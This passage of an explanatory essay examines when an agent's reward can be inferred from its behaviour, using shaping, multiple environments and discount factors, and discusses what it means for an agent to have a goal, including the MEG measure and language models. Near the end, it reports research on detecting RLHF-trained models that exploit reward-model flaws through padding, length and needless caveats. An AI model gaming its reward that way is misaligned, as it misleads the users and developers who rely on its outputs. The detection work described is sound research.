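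The result covers every data source that depends on the reward only through action values, including the behaviour of exactly optimal and soft-optimal agents. It limits what the data can guarantee, but a method may still happen to choose 1 and 0. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result relies on rewards that depend on the next state.

### Transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues proposed state-only rewards for transfer in 2017, because the restriction rules out redistribution and most shaping. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's steps from those of a learning agent, and trains the learning agent to fool the classifier. Without restrictions, the function that the classifier learns ends up as the logarithm of the expert's policy. They therefore gave it the form

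$$g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s),$$

so that $h$ could absorb the shaping and leave the reward in $g$. They proved that if the dynamics are deterministic, all states are linked and the true reward is state-only, $g$ recovers the reward and $h$ the value function, each up to a constant.

After the transition probabilities in the small random environments described earlier were replaced, a new agent trained on the learned state-only reward behaved optimally, while one trained on the learned state-action reward did only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

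They also ran two larger simulations. In the first, a point had to go left around a wall to reach a goal in a maze, and they then moved the wall so that it had to go right. Only their method with a state-only reward consistently got the point to the goal, while state-action rewards encouraged it to take the old path, which was now blocked. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and they then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The table gives mean scores over five runs with the disabled ant.

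| How the ant was controlled | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| Trained on a state-only reward from Fu and colleagues' method | 130.3 |
| Trained on a state-only reward from an earlier adversarial method | −43.4 |
| Trained on a state-action reward from the earlier method | −44.8 |
| Used a policy copied from the expert before the change | −58.8 |

With the state-only reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, but it scored less than half as much as an ant trained on the true reward. The alternatives did not move the ant forwards at all. The earlier method performed about as badly with the restriction to states as without it, so the restriction wasn't enough by itself.

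The restriction also lowered performance when the environment stayed the same. On a standard running task with a simulated "half-cheetah", Fu and colleagues' method scored 1839.8 with a state-action reward and 891.9 with a state-only one. A state-only reward can't, for example, penalize effort if effort is part of the action.

Later theory supports the diagnosis but narrows the claim. Cao and colleagues showed that linked states aren't enough when actions have random results. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem explains why state-action rewards from a single environment failed to transfer, but it also implies that such a reward can transfer if the observer determines it up to a constant in some other way, such as by watching the agent in a second environment.

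### Choosing the environments

In 2016, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh considered an experimenter who can choose the environments in which to watch an agent. According to Cao and colleagues, the experimenter can identify a state-only reward up to scale and shift by choosing suitable environments, even if the agent is exactly optimal.

A simple procedure shows how this is possible. Suppose the experimenter already knows which places have the highest and lowest rewards, and sets those rewards to 1 and 0. To find the reward at the Library, they offer the agent a choice between staying there for ever and a lottery that puts it for ever in the best place with probability $p$ and in the worst place otherwise. The agent prefers the lottery exactly when $p$ is greater than the Library's reward. In each new environment, the experimenter can set $p$ to the middle of the remaining range, halving it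 each time, so ten environments locate the reward to within about 0.001.

The experimenter learns how large the differences in reward are by varying the agent's options, so the agent's choices don't have to be noisy. The reward's scale and shift remain unknown, as with any preferences over lotteries.

The experimenter must be able to build the environments, and the agent must know the odds in each. The reward must also depend only on the state and stay the same throughout. If the agent also got a reward for gambling, its choices would no longer measure only the rewards of the places.

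### Two agents with the same reward

An observer who can't build environments may still find two agents with the same reward in different circumstances, or one agent whose circumstances change. Cao and colleagues prove that two soft-optimal agents are often enough to determine even a state-action reward up to a constant. For each agent, the formula for a soft-optimal agent's reward leaves only the value function unknown. If the agents share a reward, the two formulas must agree for every state and action:

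$$\lambda \log \pi_1(a|s) + V_1(s) - \gamma_1\,\mathbb{E}_1\left[V_1(s')\right] = \lambda \log \pi_2(a|s) + V_2(s) - \gamma_2\,\mathbb{E}_2\left[V_2(s')\right].$$

With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, this gives $nk$ linear equations for $2n$ unknown values. Adding a constant to the shared reward always gives another solution. Cao and colleagues' condition is that solutions differ only by such a change.

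Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into one that a computer can easily check. Write $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ for the matrices of transition probabilities after action $a$ in the two environments. The two agents determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2n - 1.$$

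The rank is the number of independent equations. Subtracting it from $2n$ gives the number of dimensions in which the reward can still vary. The next table applies this to the four places. The first agent has the original roads, and the second has the same reward and discount factor but different roads.

| Second agent's environment | Rank | Free dimensions of the state-action reward |
|---|---|---|
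| No second agent | – | 4 |
| The roads from Home are swapped | 5 | 3 |
| The roads from Home and from the Café are swapped | 6 | 2 |
| As above, and the right road from the Library leads back to the Library | 7 | 1 |

If we swap the roads from Home, we can tell whether the agent likes the left road or the Café. If we swap both pairs of roads, one ambiguity remains besides the constant. Every history still alternates between the two pairs of places, so we could add one number to all rewards at Home and the Office and another to all rewards at the Café and the Library without changing the agent's behaviour. The dead end at the Library removes this ambiguity by breaking the alternation.

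In the last row, seven of the eight equations are independent, so the observer can also test whether the two agents could share a reward. If the equations have no solution, either the agents have different rewards or at least one other assumption is wrong. The observer has to know both policies, both sets of dynamics, both discount factors and $\lambda$.

### Two discount factors

The two agents may also act in the same environment and differ only in their discount factors. Because shaping depends on the discount factor, a change to the reward that doesn't affect one agent's behaviour may affect the other's, and an observer who watches both can then detect the change.

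Rolland and colleagues prove that two different discount factors determine a state-action reward up to a constant under exactly the condition that one agent's behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant. To see why, suppose that neither agent's behaviour reveals some change to the reward. The change must then be shaping for both agents, with some potentials $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$:

$$\gamma_1\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Phi_1(s')\right] - \Phi_1(s) = \gamma_2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Phi_2(s')\right] - \Phi_2(s).$$

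Rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_1\Phi_1(s') - \gamma_2\Phi_2(s')\right] = \Phi_1(s) - \Phi_2(s).$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so $\gamma_1\Phi_1 - \gamma_2\Phi_2$ has the same expected value at the next state whatever the agent does. If only constants have this property, then $\gamma_1\Phi_1 - \gamma_2\Phi_2$ is a constant and $\Phi_1 - \Phi_2$ equals the same constant. With $\gamma_1 \ne \gamma_2$, both potentials must then be constant.

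A second discount factor can therefore replace the assumption that the reward is state-only, though it has the same limits. In the original example with four places, it reduces the free dimensions from four to two but can't remove the ambiguity that comes from alternation. If the agents can also stay where they are, two discount factors determine the whole state-action reward up to a constant.

In practice, the observer has to learn both discount factors from a source other than behaviour, and to know that the two agents differ in patience but want the same things.

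### Tests with simulated agents

Rolland and colleagues checked the rank condition in 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions. The rank was 35 every time, the required $2 \times 18 - 1$. They also used a grid of 100 squares where the agent's moves sometimes went astray. Lowering the rate of stray moves from 40% to 20% was enough to identify the reward up to a constant, and so was changing only the discount factor.

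Random environments are favourable cases, because exact coincidences such as the alternation between two pairs of places almost never occur in them. Estimated dynamics can mislead in the same way. If the true environments fail the condition, small random errors in the estimates will usually make them seem to pass. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a safer test, which requires the second smallest singular value of the matrix to exceed a threshold proportional to the possible error. (A singular value near zero means that the equations barely constrain some combination of the unknowns.)

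They add that their results still hold if another strongly convex function replaces the entropy bonus. This seems to also require that the agent still takes every action sometimes. In an example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour with a different bonus, an agent offered rewards of 0 and 2 always takes the 2. Lowering the 0 then doesn't change its behaviour, so the observer can't identify the reward even up to shaping.

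### Variables that the agent cannot control

Watching more agents doesn't always help. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes an exogenous variable, whose next value depends only on its present value, no number of agents is enough to identify the reward up to a constant. The weather is an example, if the agent's actions don't affect it.

An agent can't change how much sunshine it gets, so adding 5 to its reward on every sunny day raises the expected return of every policy from a given start by the same amount. This is true in a rainy country as well as a sunny one, so we can't tell whether agents like the sun by comparing their behaviour in the two countries. Restricting rewards to states doesn't help, because the weather is part of the state. Almost any realistic description of the world includes something the agent can't affect, even if only the time of day, so we can rarely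 identify the reward up to a constant outside simplified models.

This ambiguity is harmless unless the agent can control the variable, for example by choosing between the two countries.

Rolland and colleagues also show when an observer can predict behaviour in one particular new environment without identifying the reward. Every reward that fits the observed behaviour gives a correct prediction if and only if the observer would learn nothing more about the reward by watching an agent in the new environment. This condition is easier to satisfy than Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's, which covers all small changes in the dynamics, including those that give the agent some influence over the weather.

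In one experiment, wind pushed agents in random directions on a grid. Each state included the wind's direction, making 400 states in total. Watching four agents, each under different probabilities for the four wind directions, narrowed down the reward, but watching more agents did not narrow it further. The inferred reward was still wrong, but an agent trained on it behaved optimally under new wind probabilities.

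A second test used a finance model in which a firm decides how much to invest while its productivity varies for reasons outside its control. With 400 states, two firms facing different amounts of random variation gave a rank of 552, short of the required 799. The condition for prediction still held for a third firm whose productivity varied much more.

In the finance model, Rolland and colleagues could also identify the reward exactly by assuming that it was a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, the capital left after depreciation, and investment. This left only the three weights unknown. The assumption rules out a preference for high productivity as such, which is not a weighted sum of these quantities. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, with such an assumption, observing even a single agent can be enough, provided that no weighted sum of the chosen quantities could act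 as shaping or as the cost of a safety constraint. This approach depends on the observer having chosen the right quantities.

### A known last step

An agent that knows when its activity will end behaves differently as the end approaches, which gives the observer some of the benefits of a second environment. Kim and colleagues used this in 2021 for deterministic environments, and Cao and colleagues extended their result to random transitions.

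In the earlier environment, the agent can go from $A$ to $B$ or $C$, must go from $B$ to $A$, and must go from $C$ to $B$. With an unlimited future, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1$, the agent chose $B$ and $C$ equally often under two very different state-only rewards. One gave 0 at both $B$ and $C$, and the other gave −10 at $B$ and −1 at $C$. If the agent is instead at $A$ with two steps left, it collects the reward at $A$, then the reward at $B$ or $C$, and then stops. It still chooses equally often under the first reward, but under the second it chooses $C$ more than 99.9% of the time, because it no longer has time to get back to $A$.

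The same idea can determine a state-action reward. Without discounting, an observer can compare the four possible moves by watching the agent at $A$:

- With one step left, the odds of choosing $B$ over $C$ give the difference between the rewards for those two moves.
- With two steps left, the odds also depend on the move that follows, which reveals the difference between the rewards for $B \to A$ and $C \to B$.
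- With three steps left, going to $B$ lets the agent return to $A$ and choose once more, while going to $C$ takes it through $B$ and back to $A$. The odds now reveal the difference between the rewards for $A \to B$ and $C \to B$.

Together, these determine all four rewards up to a constant. Shaping no longer causes ambiguity because its potential must be zero at the end. If the potential varied between states before then, shaping would usually add different amounts to the reward at different times, but the method assumes that the reward doesn't change over time.

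Cao and colleagues prove that a long enough horizon is always enough in a deterministic environment if the agent can get from any state to any other and the lengths of its possible round trips have no common factor above 1. Here the round trips take two or three steps. In the example with four places, every round trip takes an even number of steps, so knowing the last step doesn't remove the ambiguity between the two pairs of places.

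The observer has to know when the agent expects to stop and what reward, if any, it gets for the state it stops in. They also need to watch many runs, because each number of remaining steps occurs only once per run.

### Rewards that change over time

If the reward may differ at every step, knowing the last step no longer helps. A soft-optimal agent's policy then fits infinitely many rewards, with one free number for each state at each time. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, try to choose among these rewards by assuming the true one is simple.

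One of their assumptions is that the reward changes as few times as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, looking for the longest period that an unchanging reward can explain. It records a change where that period begins, then repeats the search on the steps before it. They prove that the algorithm runs in polynomial time and finds a reward with the fewest possible changes. Their other assumption is that the rewards at all times are weighted sums of a small number of features, which the observer doesn't know in advance. Finding the smallest possible number of features is a rank minimisation problem, which they approximate with convex optimisation.

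The observer has to know the dynamics and the horizon, and correctly assume that the agent's goals seldom change or depend on few features. If the agent changes its goals often, its behaviour may still fit a reward that changes fewer times than its goals did. More than one reward can also have the smallest number of changes. In the four places, for example, raising all rewards at Home and the Office by a fixed amount affects neither the behaviour nor the number of changes over time.

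## What the results mean for saying that an agent has a goal

We can write the case for restricting goals to states as an argument in four steps:

1. Every policy maximises some utility function over histories.
2. To have a goal is to maximise a utility function over states.
3. Not every policy maximises a utility function over states.
4. So saying that an agent has a goal tells us something about its behaviour.

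Step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3, provided that "maximises" means that the policy is strictly optimal. This condition is needed because every policy is optimal under a constant reward. Step 1 only explains why anyone would want to restrict goals.

### Choices the agent never faces

Shah's construction covers everything the agent would do after any history in one environment, but not what it would do after the same history if it had different options. Suppose we could return the fruit trader to the same history three times and offer an apple or a pear, then a pear or a quince, then a quince or an apple. If the trader takes the apple, the pear and the quince in turn, no utility function over histories fits these choices. We never see this in ordinary observation, because each history comes with a single set of options.

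Shah later conceded that if we know an agent's full counterfactual behaviour, it is no longer vacuous to say that the agent maximises expected utility. He didn't think this changed much, because he was attacking an argument that assumes only that an AI system is intelligent and concludes that it is dangerous. That assumption contains no information about what the system would do in other circumstances. For a particular system, we could find out what it would do and then ask how coherent it is.

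The concession also depends on what counts as the same history. If getting an apple when the alternative was a pear is a different history from getting an apple when the alternative was a quince, the trader's choices no longer form a circle, just as they don't when outcomes are divided in Broome's way.

### Goals about how things are done

Some ordinary goals are not about states. Someone who wants to keep a promise wants to have done what they said they would, and may not care much about the result. Shah argued similarly that utility functions over snapshots of the world leave out some of what we care about, and that we have no reason to assume an AI system would have one.

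A defender of step 2 could reply that the state should include the promise. Suppose the agent in the four places has promised always to go back to the place it just came from. Its policy depends on the previous place, so each state must record at least the last two places. But, as before, no state-only reward on the eight states that record two places can make it strictly optimal to choose based on the previous place. If each state records the last three places, a reward of 1 whenever the first and third are the same makes keeping the promise strictly optimal. So the state has to show both what the agent promised and whether the agent did it.

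Recording more history in the state allows a state-only reward to cover promises, but it weakens the claim that the agent has a goal, because the reward can then also account for every other behaviour that depends on the same facts. For example, when states record three places, restricting rewards to states rules out none of the 256 policies that depend only on the last two.

Arguments about AI may not need step 2 to hold for every goal. Shah accepts that there are reasons to expect AI systems to care about states of the world, for instance that people will want systems that pursue goals. He objects only to deriving that conclusion from coherence theorems, which are not about what people will build.

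### How much the claim excludes

Step 3 holds only if the observer fixes the description of the states in advance and assumes that the agent tends to choose what it prefers, and if the same states come up in more than one choice.

We can measure how informative the claim is in bits. If we consider all deterministic policies equally likely beforehand, we need $\log_2$ of their number to specify one. Learning that the policy is strictly optimal for some state-only reward then saves us:

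- nothing, out of 1 bit, if the agent chooses once between two places and stays there;
- 0.4 of 3 bits for the fruit trader;
- 2 of 4 bits for the four places;
- 6 of 8 bits if the agent can stay or go from any of the four places to any other.

So the claim that an agent has a goal over states can leave its behaviour entirely open in one environment and determine three quarters of it in another.

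Katja Grace, in her reply to Shah for AI Impacts, argues that a claim can also be informative without excluding anything. She writes that Shah's argument is about logical implication, but what matters is how probable different behaviours are. Even if every behaviour maximises some utility function over histories, some of those functions may be much more likely than others. Very few agents will care about performing one exact sequence of twitches. On this view, step 4 could be true even if step 3 were false, but someone would have to explain where the probabilities come from.

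### Preferences inside the agent

Grace's other objection is that being able to explain an agent's behaviour as coherent does not show that the agent is coherent. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are enjoying sitting there. The other couple can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither person will give in. Both cars behave the same way by standing still, but we would expect the second to drive off eventually, when the couple settle their dispute.

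Her more realistic case is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. The program might have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it has something like internal preferences for good memberships and for money, it has wasted a dollar a week by its own standards and has a reason to change.

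Such an agent might correct itself, its makers might correct it, or it might lose out to more coherent competitors. Grace guesses that the corrections will usually be small. An agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to start wanting one particular sequence of trades. The corrected agent also wastes less, so it will tend to look more goal-directed. She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and notes that people still violate expected utility theory in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles.

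Grace's argument requires preferences that exist apart from behaviour, and she admits that it isn't obvious what in an agent would correspond to them. Inverse reinforcement learning can't identify these preferences, because it can't distinguish between rewards that produce the same behaviour. If she is right, whether an agent has a goal depends partly on its internal mechanism.

Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed Shah's essay, agrees that the theorems don't imply goal-directed behaviour but doubts that his opponents had claimed they did. She reads them as arguing the converse, that if an agent has goals, expected utility is the right mathematics for describing it. She concedes that this claim has little content without further constraints, but says it has more if we restrict the reward functions we allow. She concludes that researchers should look for better assumptions than those of the coherence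 theorems. The results on state-only rewards are one test of how much such an assumption could add.

### Appeals to simplicity

Restricting goals to states doesn't exclude rewards that merely list what the agent does. For instance, someone who knew the night watchman's reward for each place and time could predict no more than someone who had his schedule.

Ronny Fernandez proposed a test that would exclude a robot that only twitches. He suggested that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour does so by treating it as an expected utility maximiser. We could predict the robot's behaviour with a program that prints "twitch" repeatedly. We could also write a program that models the world, computes the consequences of every possible movement and picks the one that maximises a utility function for twitching, but it would be longer and predict nothing more. Changing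 the programming language changes these lengths by at most a constant.

The test would favour a goal for an agent that always takes the shortest route to one square of a maze with a million squares and four possible moves in each. Writing down its policy takes two million bits, but naming the target square takes only about 20, so a route-finding program with a target is far shorter for anyone who has a map of the maze. The policy of the agent in the example with four places takes only four bits, and no program for maximising anything is that short, so by this test that agent is too simple to have a goal.

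Like other appeals to simplicity, the test can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. Fernandez uses simplicity only to decide whether to speak of a goal at all.

Shah replied that if we could use the test to argue that AI is dangerous, we could argue the same about laptops. Many people without technical knowledge predict their laptop best by imagining that it wants something, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. Fernandez answered that he meant his definition to include harmless things, such as mice, and that a system is more dangerous when the best model of it is a more powerful optimiser. Shah's example works against a looser version of the test, in which the best model depends on what the observer knows. The length of the shortest program does not depend on the observer's knowledge, but in general no one can compute it.

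The two agree about agents that maximise an explicitly represented utility function. Shah expects such an agent to behave as if it had a goal most of the time, because a function that someone has written down must be fairly simple.

### Final and instrumental value

If an agent has a goal over states, we may still want to know what it values for its own sake and what it values only as a means. Philosophers call these final and instrumental value. The fruit trader who wants only pears values a quince only as a means of getting pears.

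Potential-based shaping can erase this distinction. Let the potential be the agent's own value function $V$. The shaped reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is then

$$R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right] - V(s) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

which researchers call the advantage of the action. For an exactly optimal agent, it is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. The fruit trader's values of 10 for the pear, 9 for the quince and 8.1 for the apple give these advantages:

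| Fruit held | Keep it | Swap it |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | −0.81 | 0 |
| Quince | −0.90 | 0 |
| Pear | 0 | −1.71 |

Under these rewards every state has a value of zero, so the trader gains nothing by looking ahead. A far-sighted trader who wants pears therefore behaves exactly like a short-sighted one who dislikes keeping apples, keeping quinces and giving up pears, each for its own sake. Almost all value is instrumental in the first description, while all of it is final in the second.

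The same thing happens with a soft-optimal agent. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that shaping its true reward with its own value function gives the logarithm of its policy. This reward only restates what the agent does, and it is also the reward we get by treating every means as an end.

An agent's advantages can't be a state-only reward if the agent prefers one action to another in any state. A state-only reward is the same whether the agent keeps a fruit or swaps it, but the advantages of those two actions are equal only if the agent is indifferent between them.

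Some smaller shifts of value from ends to means survive the restriction. Suppose the trader gets 10 for holding a pear, 9 for a quince and 8.1 for an apple. This trader likes quinces for themselves, but if both traders are exactly optimal with $\gamma = 0.9$, they make the same swaps. If they are soft-optimal with $\lambda = 1$, their frequencies differ:

| Trader | Swaps an apple for a quince | Swaps a quince for a pear |
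|---|---|---|
| Wants only pears | 66% | 68% |
| Also likes quinces | 83% | 65% |

An observer can tell these traders apart because all three fruits are linked states. When states are not all linked, as in the example of the four places, some rewards can still change without changing the agent's behaviour. The observer also has to know how far ahead the agent looks.

### Rival goals or two notations

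One could argue that a reward and its advantages express the same goal, since shaping only adds the same constant to the agent's utility for every history with a given start.

But the two descriptions can lead to different predictions. Suppose nobody offers pears any more, so a trader can still swap an apple for a quince but must then keep the quince. A far-sighted trader who wants pears no longer has a reason to swap the apple. A short-sighted trader who dislikes keeping apples will still swap it, because swapping still has no penalty and keeping the apple still has a penalty of 0.81.

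The disagreement comes from the difference in foresight. A far-sighted trader with the shaped rewards, which are defined for moves between fruits, would get −0.81 per step for keeping the apple forever, or −8.1 in total. Swapping it would give a reward of 0 at first, then −0.90 per step for keeping the quince, which also totals −8.1 when discounted to the moment of the swap. This trader is therefore indifferent between keeping the apple and swapping it, just like the trader who wants pears.

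So the two rewards are just two notations if we define them on moves and assume that the agent plans ahead. But a reward combined with an assumption about foresight is a hypothesis about the agent. "It wants pears and plans ahead" and "it dislikes keeping apples and doesn't plan ahead" are rival hypotheses, under which the agent behaves the same way until something changes. In everyday speech, we distinguish wanting something for itself from wanting it as a means mostly by considering such changes. For example, we ask whether someone would still want the quince if it no longer led to a pear.

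### A measure of goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) ask how well a goal predicts an agent's behaviour, whereas the results so far concern whether some reward fits it exactly. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict it.

They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a known utility function $U$, it compares two predictions of the agent's actions. One is that the agent chooses at random. The other comes from the soft-optimal policies for $U$, with the reliability $\beta$ (the inverse of $\lambda$) set to whatever predicts best. In a Markov decision process with $k$ actions in each state,

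$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t|s_t) - \log \frac{1}{k}\right)\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's actual policy and $\pi_\beta$ the soft-optimal one. Among all policies with the same expected utility, the soft-optimal one is the most random, so the prediction assumes as little as possible beyond the goal and how well the agent achieves it.

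Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves one way. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best soft-optimal prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. The maximum rises with the number of choices the agent makes, because each choice is another opportunity to show a goal.

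MEG doesn't change if we add a constant to the utility function or multiply it by any number other than zero. If $\beta$ were fixed, doubling the utility would make a mouse that always gets the cheese look more goal-directed, with an average log-probability of −0.018 instead of −0.13. Fitting $\beta$ prevents this because doubling the utility halves the best $\beta$. Potential-based shaping also leaves MEG unchanged if the potential is zero at the end.

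Multiplying by −1 is also allowed, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 as well. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give a negative score to any agent that does worse than chance. Without that adjustment, MEG measures how unlikely the agent's performance is to be an accident, but not whether the agent likes or hates the cheese.

### Which utility functions to allow

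When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest MEG over a set of candidate utility functions, usually all functions of some chosen variables. If those variables include the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which is Shah's objection in numerical form. They avoid this by leaving out the actions and using, for instance, only the states. They mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative, much as Fernandez's test would.

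A goal can go undetected if the chosen variables leave out too much. The mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69 if the variable is whether it gets the cheese. It scores zero if the variable is only the side on which it ends up, because it goes left half the time and right half the time. "Measuring Goal-Directedness" therefore treats MEG as a measure of the evidence of a goal that a set of variables provides, so a low score may only mean that we chose the wrong variables.

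MEG computed over state variables gives a graded version of the test for state-only rewards. No state-only reward exactly fits the agent that goes to the Café 71% of the time from Home and 60% from the Office. If it starts in either place with equal probability, moves once and stops, the best utility function of the final place predicts that it goes to the Café 65.5% of the time from both, which gives an MEG of 0.049. A utility function that may also depend on the starting place fits perfectly and gives 0.056. A goal over final places therefore achieves 88% of the maximum MEG here. This seems to me a better description of the agent than saying only that it fails the exact test, particularly when we have only estimated its frequencies.

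MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions can affect a target only through a set of intermediate variables, MEG rates the agent as at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. For example, an agent that is goal-directed about next week must also appear goal-directed about tomorrow. An observer can therefore find signs of a goal without waiting for the distant outcome, but can't tell from a high score whether the agent values the intermediate variables for their own sake or only as a means to the target.

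### Experiments in a small grid

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner, and the goal is in the top right, with cliff squares between them along the top row. The agent gets 10 in the goal square, −10 in the cliff squares and −1 elsewhere. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square further up than it intended. They computed MEG for this reward and also for the best utility function over states that a small neural network could find. In one experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to four. In another, they made the agent take random actions a given share of the time.

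| Agent | MEG for the given reward | MEG for the best state utility found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random actions | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% random actions | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% random actions | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% random actions | 0.008 | 0.091 |

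A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The score for the true reward therefore falls as the goal grows, though not quite steadily. The score for the best utility function stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its route better than the true reward does. This is a reason not to assume that the highest-scoring utility function is the agent's actual one.

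The numbers in the last column are lower bounds, since the network may fail to find the best function. It evidently failed in the first row, because its score there is below that of the given reward.

The sharp fall from 37.8 to 2.4 is probably related to the assumed noise. A soft-optimal agent rarely makes a mistake that loses a lot of reward, but an agent that acts at random 10% of the time also does this next to the cliff. To match that agent's losses, the soft-optimal policy has to be much more random everywhere, which makes it predict the agent's behaviour badly. A person watching the agent would probably still say that it was trying to reach the goal.

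Computing the measure also requires running different policies in the environment, which may be infeasible for large problems. The measure weights each situation by how often the agent gets into it, so two nearly identical policies can have very different scores if they differ in the first move. The paper suggests that testing systems under changed conditions might distinguish true goals from ones that happen to fit the behaviour.

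### Language models

MacDermott and colleagues warn that we would learn little by measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. The text is the model's action, so some utility function will always fit it. Later work on language models has therefore looked for other approaches.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a model a goal and measures how hard the model tries to achieve it. The researchers estimate what the model could achieve in a block-building task if it used its capabilities fully, then compare this with what it does achieve. A score of 1 means that the model uses its capabilities fully, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. A model that is bad at measuring blocks won't build the highest tower, but it can still score 1. The method doesn't need to infer the goal, because the task supplies it, but it can't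 detect a goal that nobody asked the model to pursue.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) looks inside the model for representations relevant to a goal. It argues against relying on behaviour alone because observers can then identify a goal only if they see everything, the agent is an optimal maximiser that generalises perfectly to new environments, and they can design those environments. The paper considers these strong assumptions unlikely to hold for agents built from language models.

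Others have tried to recover a reward from a language model's outputs anyway. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, study models that developers have trained with human feedback. In this kind of training, a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that score highly without moving too far from its original behaviour. If the training reaches its optimum, the reward for answering prompt $x$ with $y$ is

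$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_E(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} + c(x),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi_E$ is the trained one and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for moving away. This is the formula for a soft-optimal agent with a single decision, except that the agent is drawn towards the original model's habits instead of towards equal frequencies.

Beigi and colleagues prove that their method identifies the reward only up to a constant $c(x)$ for each prompt, which the outputs leave completely free. In the terms used for the four places, each prompt is a state and each answer is an action. The history ends after the answer, where the potential has to be zero, so shaping only subtracts $\Phi(x)$, which is the same for every answer. We can learn from the outputs that the model favours a polite refusal over a rude one, but not whether it would favour receiving this prompt over another,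 because it never chooses its prompts.

They estimated the reward by training a network to pick out the trained model's answer when it was mixed with four answers from the original model. They tested this on five known reward models, using Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, as the original model. The recovered reward agreed with the known one on 84% to 88% of comparisons between pairs of answers, and the rank correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. (The paper's introduction gives the correlation as at least 0.89 in all cases, which doesn't match the paper's table.) They then trained new models on the recovered rewards. A GPT-4 judge preferred the new models' answers to those of the models they were imitating 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

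The practical aim was to find out whether training had taught the model to exploit flaws in the reward model. In one test the flaw was a preference for long answers. Breaking the recovered reward down into features revealed 22 that made unusually large contributions to the reward of bad answers, including restatement, padding and unnecessary caveats. The method needs a few hundred known examples of the bad behaviour, so it may miss flaws nobody has noticed yet.

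These results show that the recovered reward is useful for predicting and changing the model's answers, but they are weaker evidence that the model has a goal. The formula yields a reward for any two models that give every answer some probability, whether the second model learned by maximising a reward, by copying examples or in some other way. In the tests, the researchers knew which reward had shaped the model. For a model with an unknown history, finding a reward that fits would be no more evidence of a goal than Shah's utility function is. A simple reward recovered from some prompts would be stronger evidence if it predicted how the model's answers change on quite different prompts.
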